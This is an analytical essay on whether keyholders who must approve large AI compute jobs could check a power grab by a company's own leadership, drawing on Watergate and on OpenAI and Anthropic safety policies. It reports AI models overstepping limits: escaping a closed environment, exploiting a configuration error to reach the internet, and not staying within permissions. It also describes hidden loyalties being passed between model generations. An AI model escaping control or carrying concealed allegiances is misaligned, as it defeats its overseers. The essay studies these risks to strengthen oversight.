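# Why keyholders inside an AI firm cannot check a power grab by its own leadership

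## Keys to AI compute, and how a company's leaders could misuse them

Frontier AI companies build the most capable AI systems, and train and run them on many thousands of specialised chips. One proposed safeguard against misuse would require several people or organisations to each approve a large or sensitive job before it could start on these chips. Each approval is a key, and whoever has the right to give or refuse it is a keyholder. The proposal has obvious appeal as a protection against a rogue employee, but it is less clear how much it would achieve against someone who runs the company and can hire, dismiss and reorganise the keyholders.

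### Why compute matters

"Compute" means computing power. AI companies use it first to train a system, which learns from data in one long run across thousands of linked chips. Running the finished system, which engineers call inference, takes more compute every time the system answers a question or does a piece of work. Inference matters more as companies turn to AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. An agent occupies chips for as long as it works, so the number of agents a company can run at once depends on how many chips it can give them.

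*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from a forecast that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the computation in a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If AI software came to match the brain's efficiency, the company could run the equivalent of between one million workers (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³), all able to work around the clock. That is a big assumption and the range is enormous, but even the low estimate would put a workforce of a million under one company's control.

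People who want to govern AI focus on compute partly because it is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Outsiders can detect a big training run because it needs buildings and a great deal of electricity, suppliers can refuse to provide the chips, and the operations can be counted. Data, algorithms and finished models are files, which are easy to copy. Compute is also closely related to what a system can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites analyses in which the compute behind a model correlated at over 95 per cent with its scores on standard tests. A lock on compute would therefore cover most of what makes a frontier company powerful, at least until better methods let people get the same results from fewer chips.

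### What several approvals would mean in practice

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the simplest form of the idea, a computer system that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies it to AI chips. Several parties use digital votes and vetoes to control a metaphorical "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and inference jobs. Each party approves a job by signing it with a secret code that only it holds, and the chips begin work only after checking that every required signature is there. The nearest precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that needs more than one authorised person to open it.

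The 2024 paper suggests government regulators, independent auditors or an international body as keyholders when keys are used within a single country. A scheme in which most keyholders are the company's own employees already departs from that proposal.

Under a *k-of-n rule*, an action needs approval from at least k of n keyholders. Suppose a company names five keyholders: its head of security, its head of safety research, its general counsel (the chief lawyer), its chief scientist and an outside auditor. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a training run above a set size can start once any three of them approve, and there are ten possible groups of three. Blocking the run takes three refusals, because two refusals still leave three people who might approve. In general, blocking an action takes n − k + 1 refusals.

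A 3-of-5 rule gives no single keyholder a veto, meaning the power to stop an action by refusing to approve it. A 5-of-5 rule gives every keyholder a veto, but then one stubborn or unreachable person can halt good work. This holds only if whoever wants the approval cannot replace the keyholders.

Keyholders also need to know what they are approving, but the details of a training run are often trade secrets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a separate problem from the locking mechanism. It suggests carefully limiting what keyholders see, perhaps with cryptographic proofs that confirm a claim about a run without disclosing its other details. The paper also warns that vetoes concentrate power in the people who hold them and can block desirable progress.

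None of this hardware exists yet. In April 2026 Ansari graded cryptographic multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and found no prototype. Nobody has settled how to safeguard the signing codes, what should happen when a keyholder fails to respond, or who selects the keyholders. The last question matters most when the chief executive is the one misbehaving. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already suspend or restrict customers who break their rules, but they cannot do this to a company running its own data centres. If such a company wanted keys today, it would have to build them mostly from its own access software and procedures, which its engineers can change.

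### How a leader could turn the company's AI into political power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published the fullest account of the threat in April 2025 through Forethought, a research institute. They consider AI systems far more capable than those of that date, able to outperform top human experts at tasks like weapons development, strategic planning and breaking into computers. They start from the premise that seizing a country has always taken many people. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains that the plotters in a military coup must persuade the rest of the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded, so that nobody wants to be seen resisting. A head of state who dismantles democracy from within needs officials, judges and legislators to go along. Any of these people may refuse, and needing their support limits how brazen a leader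 can be. Sufficiently capable AI could do their work instead.

Davidson and colleagues call an AI system's obedience to one person *singular loyalty*. At present, a chief executive with an illegitimate plan needs engineers, lawyers and security staff to carry it out, and any of them might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If obedient AI systems take over those jobs, the people who could have objected to the plan or reported it will no longer be involved. A chief executive can order that replacement and, in a private company, may find it easy to insist that the new systems obey the company's leaders. Outsiders who rent the same AI, by contrast, must accept the company's restrictions. Developers can train AI systems not to obey in this way. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes the constitution that Anthropic has written for its Claude models, which says Claude should refuse to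 help concentrate power illegitimately even when Anthropic itself asks. But Anthropic's later leaders could rewrite that document.

Hidden loyalty is harder to see because the AI system appears to serve whoever has bought or deployed it while working for someone else's interests. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a chief executive could have one generation pass a concealed allegiance to the next, until a government or an army installs a descendant of the original. A foreign intelligence service would have to break into the development process to attempt this, whereas the chief executive runs that process and has a large say in how much of it auditors see. The danger lies mostly in the future. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that nobody could easily do this to a prominent system without coworkers noticing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*,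 judged that current models still lacked the awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, though they might gain both in the near future.

The remaining danger is *exclusive access*, which does not require disloyal software. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and in some cases never to release them. The public gets a restricted version months later, if at all. A chief executive could demand immediate, unmonitored access to the unrestricted version and justify this on grounds of productivity or legal risk. The chief executive can also direct chips to a favoured project. Even if every employee could use the same model, someone able to run a hundred thousand copies of it would have capabilities that the others lack. Keys on compute address this form of the threat most directly.

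These dangers reinforce one another. A loyal AI workforce could hide loyalties in its successors, and exclusive access to the best systems would leave outside auditors with weaker tools for finding those loyalties.

Davidson and colleagues favour something close to keys. They suggest that research projects using a lot of compute should need sign-off from more people, since large projects are more likely to produce hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect, or powerful models without safeguards. They also want security that holds up against the most senior executives. They concede that a powerful leader might remove many such protections while seizing power, but give three reasons to build them anyway. Some protections, such as government oversight, are beyond any one leader's control. A leader would find it awkward to abolish a safeguard that imposes little burden and has a good public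 justification. And many people who would take power if it were easily available would never seek it out.

The best case for checks inside the company seems to be their effect on opportunists, because an executive must do something deliberate, and probably visible, to get past even a removable lock. Such a lock is much less reassuring if an executive has already decided to seize power.

Concentrated access is also not a catastrophe in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a reasonable standard of proof for claims that such access leads to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone making such a claim has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction, which would include keys, fail.

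### What counts as a power grab

A *power grab* here means an attempt to gain power over a state or society by illegitimate means, with the help of the firm's AI. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit wants something much more modest at first, and may sincerely believe that holding back would lead to disaster. The early steps can look lawful. Lobbying is legal, and a search for security flaws looks much the same whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. A keyholder asked to approve a block of compute may see only a request for compute.

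A successful power grab could disable the institutions that would otherwise correct it, so a check that works by penalizing leaders afterwards may come too late. Other kinds of corporate trouble are usually easier to correct. If a chief executive releases a product too early, the harm tends to become public, and customers, regulators and courts can respond. The chief executive also usually has some interest in hearing from a worried safety team beforehand. In a commercial dispute, the opponent has lawyers and a contract, and money can often settle the matter.

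Most security measures address theft by a junior insider. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) defines the insider threat as employees or contractors with privileged access who misuse, steal or tamper with a company's internal models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) gives the example of a man whom US prosecutors charged with taking AI trade secrets from his employer, Google, to start his own company in China. Such insiders are hard to stop, and leading developers admit that they cannot yet defend against the most sophisticated ones. But because the company is the victim, everyone above the thief has a reason to want the thief caught. A security officer who finds something odd can report it upwards and expect support, unless the suspect is the chief executive, who would then receive the report.

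No attempted power grab of this kind is on record, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would try one, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from ordinary coups. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though Davidson notes that they are very rare in robust democracies. More evidence comes from struggles for control inside companies, and from what happened to employees and directors who tried to restrain their leaders over less serious matters. All of these cases differ from the one at issue in at least one important way, because the people in them still needed other people.

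### Who appoints whom

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive chooses the senior officers, sometimes with the board's consent, and the officers hire the staff. *Removal power*, the power to dismiss or replace someone or to abolish their post, mostly follows the same chain. The board learns much of what it knows from the executives it supervises. Company law adds duties and the possibility of lawsuits, and some AI companies have added unusual governance structures.

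Four of the five keyholders in the earlier example rank below the chief executive in this chain, and only the board and the shareholders rank above the chief executive. A *controlling shareholder* is a person or group with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. In some companies the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, so the directors owe their seats to the person they supervise. The company's *leadership* can therefore mean the chief executive, the controlling shareholder, or a small group acting with either of them.

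## The argument that a removable keyholder has no veto

Suppose the head of safety research at an AI company holds a key, and refuses to approve a large job that the chief executive wants to run. The chief executive dismisses her that afternoon, gives her post to a deputy and asks again. If the deputy approves, the refusal has cost the company a few hours. The case against inside keyholders is mostly a general version of this story. It has four premises:

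1. The action cannot go ahead without the keyholder's approval.
2. Leadership has removal power over the keyholder.
3. Leadership can use that power, and install a successor, before the refusal has defeated the action.
4. At least one person whom leadership could install will approve.

If all four hold, the refusal delays the action but doesn't stop it, so the keyholder has no veto. Requiring several approvals only makes more work for leadership, which can keep replacing keyholders until enough of them approve.

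Whether a keyholder has a veto depends on whether the person seeking approval can dismiss her. The same head of safety research has a real veto over an engineer who wants to start an unauthorised training run, because the engineer cannot dismiss her. The conclusion is also about what leadership can do, which may differ from what it will do. A chief executive may back down because the head of safety research argues well, or because dismissing her would look terrible. She then has influence, perhaps a great deal, but only for as long as the chief executive tolerates her.

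### Objections to the premises

The argument assumes that leadership needs the keyholder's approval to act, which may often be untrue. A leader may be able to split a job into pieces too small to trigger the rule, or tell engineers to change the access software. This is a fair objection to the premise, but it makes the keyholder's position weaker, because a refusal that leadership can ignore does not even cause a delay. The rest of the argument therefore assumes that the lock works as designed.

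A company can limit its power to remove a keyholder by promising her a fixed term or agreeing to dismiss her only for serious misconduct. She can sue if it breaks the promise, but she may win her case long after someone else has approved the job. The chips could instead accept only a secret code that she alone knows, so that dismissing her would leave the job locked. But keyholders die, fall ill and lose their codes, so any workable scheme needs a procedure for cancelling one code and enrolling another. Whoever controls that procedure can replace the keyholder. If an outsider controls it, leadership cannot replace her without the outsider's consent, which makes the outsider the real check.

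A keyholder who holds out for a few days before being removed might still ruin a plot if it depends on surprise, or on a political crisis that will be over in a week. She can also use those days to warn people. This objection is serious when the refusal catches leadership unprepared. But a patient chief executive can replace keyholders who might refuse months ahead, in what looks like a routine reorganisation. Nobody then refuses, so there is no delay and no obvious cause for alarm.

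The premise about compliant successors is probably the easiest to doubt. Some orders are so plainly wrong that nearly everyone would refuse them, and if the whole staff refuses, leadership may have nobody to install. But leadership needs only one willing person for each key and does not have to tell that person much. A successor may approve a request for compute in good faith if it comes with a plausible business reason. Another may approve it because they believe someone worse would do so if they refused.

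One could also accept all four premises and reply that a veto is too high a standard. Many checks on power work by attaching serious consequences to misconduct. Davidson and colleagues argue that even removable safeguards can deter opportunists, and the four premises do not refute this. But if leadership could dismiss keyholders without consequences, the keys would deter hardly anyone. The deterrent comes from whoever would impose those consequences, such as a court, a regulator, important customers or staff who would leave.

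### What a real veto requires

A keyholder needs five things before her refusal can stop a determined leader, and the leader has a way of attacking each of them.

| Condition | What the keyholder needs | How leadership could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She knows what the job is for and can check the description | Present a political operation as routine agent work |
| Authority | The rules let her refuse this action on her own judgement | Shorten the list of actions that need approval |
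| Time | She can finish her review before the job starts, and silence counts as refusal | Set a deadline after which the job starts anyway |
| Security of tenure | Leadership cannot end her post, pay or budget, directly or through others | Dismiss her, or dismiss whoever protects her |
| A binding refusal | The chips will not run the job, or the law makes the order void and people obey the law | Use other chips, or find people who will ignore the law |

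*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list in answer to the broader question of who still controls frontier AI. It defines control as the real ability of identifiable people and institutions to notice a serious problem, contest the decision, and block or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. These people need information, authority, independence and time. The paper distinguishes this *institutional control* from *technical control*, meaning whether anyone could in fact monitor or stop the system. A binding refusal needs both, because a working off switch gives little protection if nobody is free to use it.

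Control in this sense goes further than a veto. A keyholder responds to requests, but someone with control also looks for problems and can halt a running system. The difference matters because a leader might get approval for one purpose and then use the compute for another.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want people to answer for failing to step in. A keyholder who approves everything without reading it still has a veto, but she is useless as a safeguard. They cite the 2023 collapse of Credit Suisse, whose Swiss supervisor had raised concerns for years and used many of its broad powers, but never the strongest. They also treat a power to stop as only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation.

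The paper's test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". It applies this test to Anthropic's plan of September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The paper notes that bank supervisors have protections that the plan leaves out. The bank does not pay them, and they can escalate a concern through a known series of steps, at the end of which they can act. The paper proposes adding what would amount to an external key, a person with authority to stop certain actions, including any training run above a published compute threshold.

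Rosenbacke and colleagues reason that the company could not dismiss this person, who would not report to the chief executive. This seems too quick, because a company can end its contract with someone who has never reported to anyone inside it. They concede as much elsewhere, warning that a laboratory that would lose years of work to a stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work to another jurisdiction. They therefore see a contract as a first step and think lasting oversight will need legislation.

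Two historical examples show how one person's refusal can block an action. Under Sweden's constitution of 1809, a decision by the king was void unless a minister also signed it. This legal bar works if the officials who would carry out the decision care whether it is valid. The US Air Force's two-person rule uses a physical bar. Two officers must turn two keys at the same moment, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. This stops either officer from acting alone, but it does not protect against someone who can choose both officers.

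### Counting the keys leadership can fill

Suppose an action needs approval from k of n keyholders, and leadership can give m of the keys to people who will approve. If m ≥ k, leadership can act alone. Otherwise, it needs k − m more approvals from the other n − m keyholders.

The company in the earlier example has four inside keyholders and an outside auditor. If leadership can fill all four inside posts, m is 4, and neither a 3-of-5 nor a 4-of-5 rule gives any protection. Only a 5-of-5 rule makes the auditor's approval necessary. If the company can also end the auditor's contract at will, m rises to 5 and even the 5-of-5 rule gives no protection.

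Adding more keyholders inside the company does not solve the problem. Suppose a company requires nine approvals out of ten and leadership can fill nine of the posts. Leadership can still act alone, just as it could under a rule requiring one approval out of two, though it may have to replace more people first. This also assumes that the number of keyholders and the number of required approvals stay fixed. A leader who can amend the rule may find it easier to lower the requirement to one approval than to replace anybody.

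### How many candidates leadership would need

The number m depends on how many compliant people leadership can find. Suppose each candidate for a post would comply with probability 0.2, regardless of what the others do. This figure is illustrative, as nobody has measured the real one. The chance that ten candidates all refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one who complies is about 89 per cent.

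It takes 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 candidates on average to fill one key, and 15 to fill three. Luck makes a considerable difference. Ten candidates would include at least three who comply only about 32 per cent of the time, and twenty would do so about 79 per cent of the time. Changing the assumed probability changes the picture a good deal:

| Chance that a candidate complies | Chance of at least one in ten | Average number of candidates for one key | Average number for three keys |
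|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 2 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 89% | 5 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 20 | 60 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 100 | 300 |

The calculation shows that moderate individual integrity, with four people in five refusing, gives little protection if leadership can keep asking. Replacement might still fail if only one person in a hundred would comply, because the company could run out of qualified candidates, or at least attract a lot of attention while looking for them.

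Leaders also choose replacements rather than drawing them at random. A chief executive who has worked with the same people for years has some idea who will say yes and can ask that person first. The averages in the table are therefore too high for a leader who judges people well.

People also don't decide independently. After two respected colleagues have resigned over an order, the next candidate knows something is wrong and may be more likely to refuse. But compliance can spread too. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes a tactic from *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. The plotters gather the senior commanders and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Nobody objects, and each commander can take the others' silence for support. A chief executive could try something similar by telling each new keyholder that the rest have already signed.

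### The dismissals of 20 October 1973

One test of this argument came in October 1973, when President Richard Nixon wanted to remove Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in and related allegations against the president and his staff. Cox was insisting that the White House obey a court order to hand over tape recordings of Nixon's conversations.

Cox had strong formal protection. Judge Gesell explains in *Nader v. Bork* (1973) that a Justice Department regulation with the force of law barred his removal "except for extraordinary improprieties on his part". Cox also did not serve at the president's pleasure. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, had appointed him and had chosen to limit his own power to dismiss him. But Cox's security depended on Richardson, whom Nixon could replace.

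Richardson refused to dismiss Cox and resigned. In his letter, published with Nixon's *Letter Accepting the Resignation of Elliot L. Richardson as Attorney General* (1973), he cited the "firm and repeated commitments" he had made to protect the prosecutor's independence. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. According to Lawfare, Ruckelshaus said he had resigned, while the White House said it had fired him. Solicitor General Robert Bork, next in line, signed the letter dismissing Cox. The White House announced the dismissal shortly before 8:30 that evening, according to an Associated Press report in the Southern Illinoisan (1973). Cox had defied Nixon at a press conference earlier that day, so the two refusals at the top of the Justice Department delayed the president by a matter of hours.

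Nixon (1973) justified the order with a reason any chief executive might use. In *Letter Directing the Acting Attorney General To Discharge the Director*, he told Bork that the government could not function if its employees were free to ignore the president's instructions. He also wrote that he expected the investigations to continue "with full vigor".

A Justice Department chronology in the Reagan Library's *Robert Bork Nomination* (1987) file gives Bork's reasons for firing Cox. Officials compiled it to prepare for his Supreme Court confirmation hearings, and it is favourable to him. By this account, Richardson had made it clear that Nixon would get rid of Cox "one way or another". Bork had made no promise to the Senate, nobody came after him in the line of succession, and he feared the department would fall apart while the White House searched for someone willing to do it. He considered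 resigning straight after dismissing Cox, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay.

If the account is right, Bork complied partly because he thought a refusal would only cause delay. The argument against removable keyholders is therefore somewhat self-fulfilling, because candidates who believe it have less reason to refuse, and their compliance helps make it true.

Bork did not follow every White House order, however. The Reagan Library chronology, citing a 1975 *Newsweek* item, reports that Nixon's chief of staff, Alexander Haig, told Bork to fire three of Cox's senior lawyers as well. Bork refused because it would have delayed the investigation unreasonably, and he kept Cox's staff at work as Justice Department employees. This counts in favour of inside checks, because Nixon found someone to dismiss the prosecutor but did not gain control of the prosecution. A chief executive who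 installs a new keyholder might also find that the newcomer refuses some orders.

The court took much longer to rule on Cox's dismissal than Bork took to carry it out. On 23 October Bork cancelled the regulation that had protected Cox and backdated the cancellation by two days. Gesell ruled on 14 November that the dismissal was illegal. He called the cancellation "simply a ruse" because the department had brought back an almost identical regulation in less than three weeks. He also found that the promises to the Senate, whatever their moral weight, had no legal effect.

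Twenty-five days after Cox lost his job, Judge Gesell ruled the dismissal unlawful but refused to order his return. Cox had not joined the lawsuit or asked for his post back, and a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, had taken office on 5 November. Gesell thought that restricting Jaworski's investigation would harm the public interest. The case shows that an unlawful dismissal can take effect at once and soon become awkward to reverse, even for a judge who condemns it. Because the refusal rested on these particular circumstances, it does not show that courts can never restore a dismissed official in time.

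### When a dismissal alerts outsiders

Cox could not stop his own removal, but it alerted the public that something was wrong. Gallup's *More Said 'Fire Nixon' After Nixon Fired Cox* describes a survey that was already under way that weekend. Three in ten of those interviewed on 19 and 20 October wanted Nixon out of office, compared with 45 per cent of those interviewed over the next two days. The comparison is rough because different people answered before and after the dismissal. Support for removing Nixon fell to 28 per cent later in the month, but it had reached 38 per cent by early November and stayed at 35 per cent or higher for as long as Gallup asked the question, through May 1974.

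Time reported that by 24 October, more than 220,000 telegrams had arrived and members of Congress had introduced over 20 resolutions in response to Cox's dismissal. According to UNC Libraries' *Nixon vs the Senate Subpoenas*, Nixon agreed on 23 October, three days after the dismissal, to hand over the subpoenaed tapes, and the House of Representatives began the impeachment process on 30 October. The same account reports that Jaworski demanded further tapes and won a unanimous Supreme Court ruling on 24 July 1974. Nixon announced his resignation two weeks later.

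The dismissal clearly made Nixon's position worse, but it did not cause all of this, since he was already in serious trouble over Watergate. Some of the reasons it hurt him would be hard to reproduce inside an AI company. Cox had explained his position on television, and two senior officials had publicly given up their jobs. The people they alarmed included judges and legislators whom Nixon could not dismiss. The tapes also still existed, so an order to hand them over was still useful months later.

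A chief executive has many innocent reasons to dismiss a senior employee, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a dismissal is part of a power grab. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one chief executive in a hundred is planning a power grab, and that 80 per cent of the plotters and 10 per cent of the rest dismiss a keyholder in a given year. An outsider who knows only that a keyholder was dismissed should put the chance of a plot at about 7 per cent (0.008 ÷ (0.008 + 0.099)).

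The dismissal is much stronger evidence of a plot if the outsider can also see a record showing that it came within a day of a refusal. If 80 per cent of plotters would dismiss a keyholder that soon after a refusal, but only 0.5 per cent of the others would, the chance of a plot rises to about 62 per cent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want such a record made of each consequential decision before anyone acts on it, showing who objected and who overrode the objection. An outside supervisor would read it in full.

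Outsiders must also act quickly enough. Let d be the time leadership needs to install a compliant successor, s the time from the start of the job until nobody can undo its effects, and r the time outsiders need to learn of the dismissal and intervene. The signal can prevent the harm only if r is less than d + s.

In 1973 the time needed to replace the keyholder (d) was only a few hours, but the time left before the harm became irreversible (s) was long because the tapes survived. Outsiders could therefore take ten days to begin an impeachment process and nine months to obtain the Supreme Court ruling. If leadership could replace a keyholder in two days, and the resulting operation became irreversible thirty days later, outsiders would have 32 days to find out and stop it, which is too little time for a court that needs nine months.

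Involving the outsiders before a dismissal takes effect can avoid this race. The Justice Department did this when it restored the special prosecutor's office. Its new regulation, as Gesell notes, allowed no dismissal, even for extraordinary improprieties, unless the president found a consensus among specified congressional leaders. The Reagan Library chronology describes this as approval from six of eight leaders, from both parties and both houses. A comparable rule for compute would freeze a departing holder's key until an outsider had accepted the successor.

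## Officers, safety teams and AI systems as keyholders

The obvious candidates for keyholders inside an AI company are the people who already review its riskiest decisions, such as a safety officer or the head of a team that tests new models. They understand the technology and tend to see problems early. But they work for the chief executive, and their authority is delegated, so someone higher up can take it back. A safety officer can stop a release only because a company policy allows it, the post exists and a team supplies the evidence. Leadership could remove that power by rewriting the policy or dissolving the team, without dismissing the officer.

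Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, describes one such post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, reviews major contracts and checks whether safety work has enough resources. Staff write a regular report on the risks of the company's models, and the officer and the chief executive decide whether the report is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. If each needs the other's agreement, the officer holds one key under a 2-of-2 rule. The policy does not explain what happens if they disagree. It describes the officer as a member of staff and gives the post no fixed term or special protection from dismissal.

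The chief executive cannot rewrite this policy alone. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in appointing directors. This is a real constraint, but it comes from the board rather than the officer. A chief executive who had replaced the officer would also have a more willing partner in proposing changes.

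### OpenAI's safety teams, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work many times. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month that the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received that compute, so it evidently had no way to enforce the promise.

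OpenAI also broke up its AGI readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. It had created a mission alignment team a month earlier to promote its stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam had left OpenAI by August. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left.

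The most disputed change is to the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, which the company denies. A spokesperson told The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

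OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported. He may be right that this improves safety work. The Next Web points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them, while specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch more problems. But sitting beside the engineers could also make it harder for a specialist to refuse a key, because the people waiting for approval are close colleagues. Much depends on whether the specialists answer mainly to the head of safety or to the people building the product.

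OpenAI made each of these changes on its own authority. If a safety team held a key, the company could take it away by reorganising the team. The changes don't show that OpenAI was trying to get rid of people who might refuse something. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and several of these changes came as team leaders left. But a chief executive with worse motives could give the same explanations.

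### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A safety officer is in a stronger position when the company has promised in advance to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic used to make such a promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

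Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower commitments. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not matched. It no longer promises to stop when a less careful rival is close behind.

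Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one developer might leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and some of the protections it would need later might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which called the highest level of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later protections loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

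These are serious reasons that people with no interest in power could hold, but they did not convince critics. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now put no weight on any AI company's safety promises. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

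A subordinate can invoke a duty to pause, but not a freedom to pause that belongs to whoever runs the company. Until 23 February, an officer who refused to approve a dangerous model could cite a general commitment to stop. From 24 February, unless one of the narrower commitments applied, the officer had to persuade the chief executive that stopping was a good idea.

The old pledge was also open to revision. In May 2025, the same month that Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, it amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the threats that the new security standard had to withstand. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it was significant for restraining leadership, because few insiders are better placed than a chief executive.

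The 2026 rewrite also strengthened some checks. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks others already pose, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. Since late April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and have a say in who conducts it. The chief executive cannot simply reassign the people who now hold these powers.

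In its policy, Anthropic says it thinks that once AI can greatly accelerate research, developers should show that even insiders with the most access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders. Such a system might well expose a rogue engineer, but it would be less effective against a chief executive who decides who sees the results.

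### When OpenAI stopped its own work

The best evidence for internal checks is that OpenAI repeatedly halted valuable work in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

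Another pause followed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause also covered internal use of these models.

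During that pause, OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

These decisions were expensive. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to show that it could release products on time. Yet people inside the company found problems, their findings reached someone with the power to act, and the work stopped. These cases are evidence that safety staff at AI companies have some influence over what their companies do.

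Testing whether an inside holder has a veto, however, would require a case in which leadership wanted to go ahead and someone below it prevented this. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's leadership agreed to all of these stops. A company whose safety staff had a veto would probably have paused in these circumstances, but so would one whose staff could only advise a chief executive who listened. The pauses are therefore good evidence that safety staff had influence, but very limited evidence about whether they had a veto.

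Vetoes inside the firm may still exist but rarely become visible. If a safety officer blocked a chief executive in private, the public might see only a late product. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said who decided to slow its next model in August, so the public record does not rule out a private veto.

OpenAI's leadership had its own reasons to stop agents from breaking into other companies' computers, but in a power grab, the AI would be doing what leadership asked. A model would pass a test for whether it exceeds its permissions if the chief executive had granted those permissions.

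### Audit, tenure and whistleblowing

One remedy is to let safety staff raise concerns without going through the chief executive. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Schuett, 2024) argues that AI companies should have an internal audit team, as is common in large firms. The team would examine whether the company's risk controls work, stay independent of senior management and report directly to the board. It could also receive concerns from whistleblowers, which would give staff somewhere to report a chief executive. Schuett acknowledges that senior management can capture the auditors. Even when auditors remain independent, they inform the board and cannot block anything themselves.

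Anthropic's staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on the reports. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Version 3.0 of the policy contains no equivalent guarantee for complaints about the chief executive, although Anthropic has since expanded its reporting channels in a separate policy. Stix and colleagues propose going further by creating one body to monitor how a company uses its most advanced AI internally and another to oversee decisions about that use. With either body, it would matter who appoints the members.

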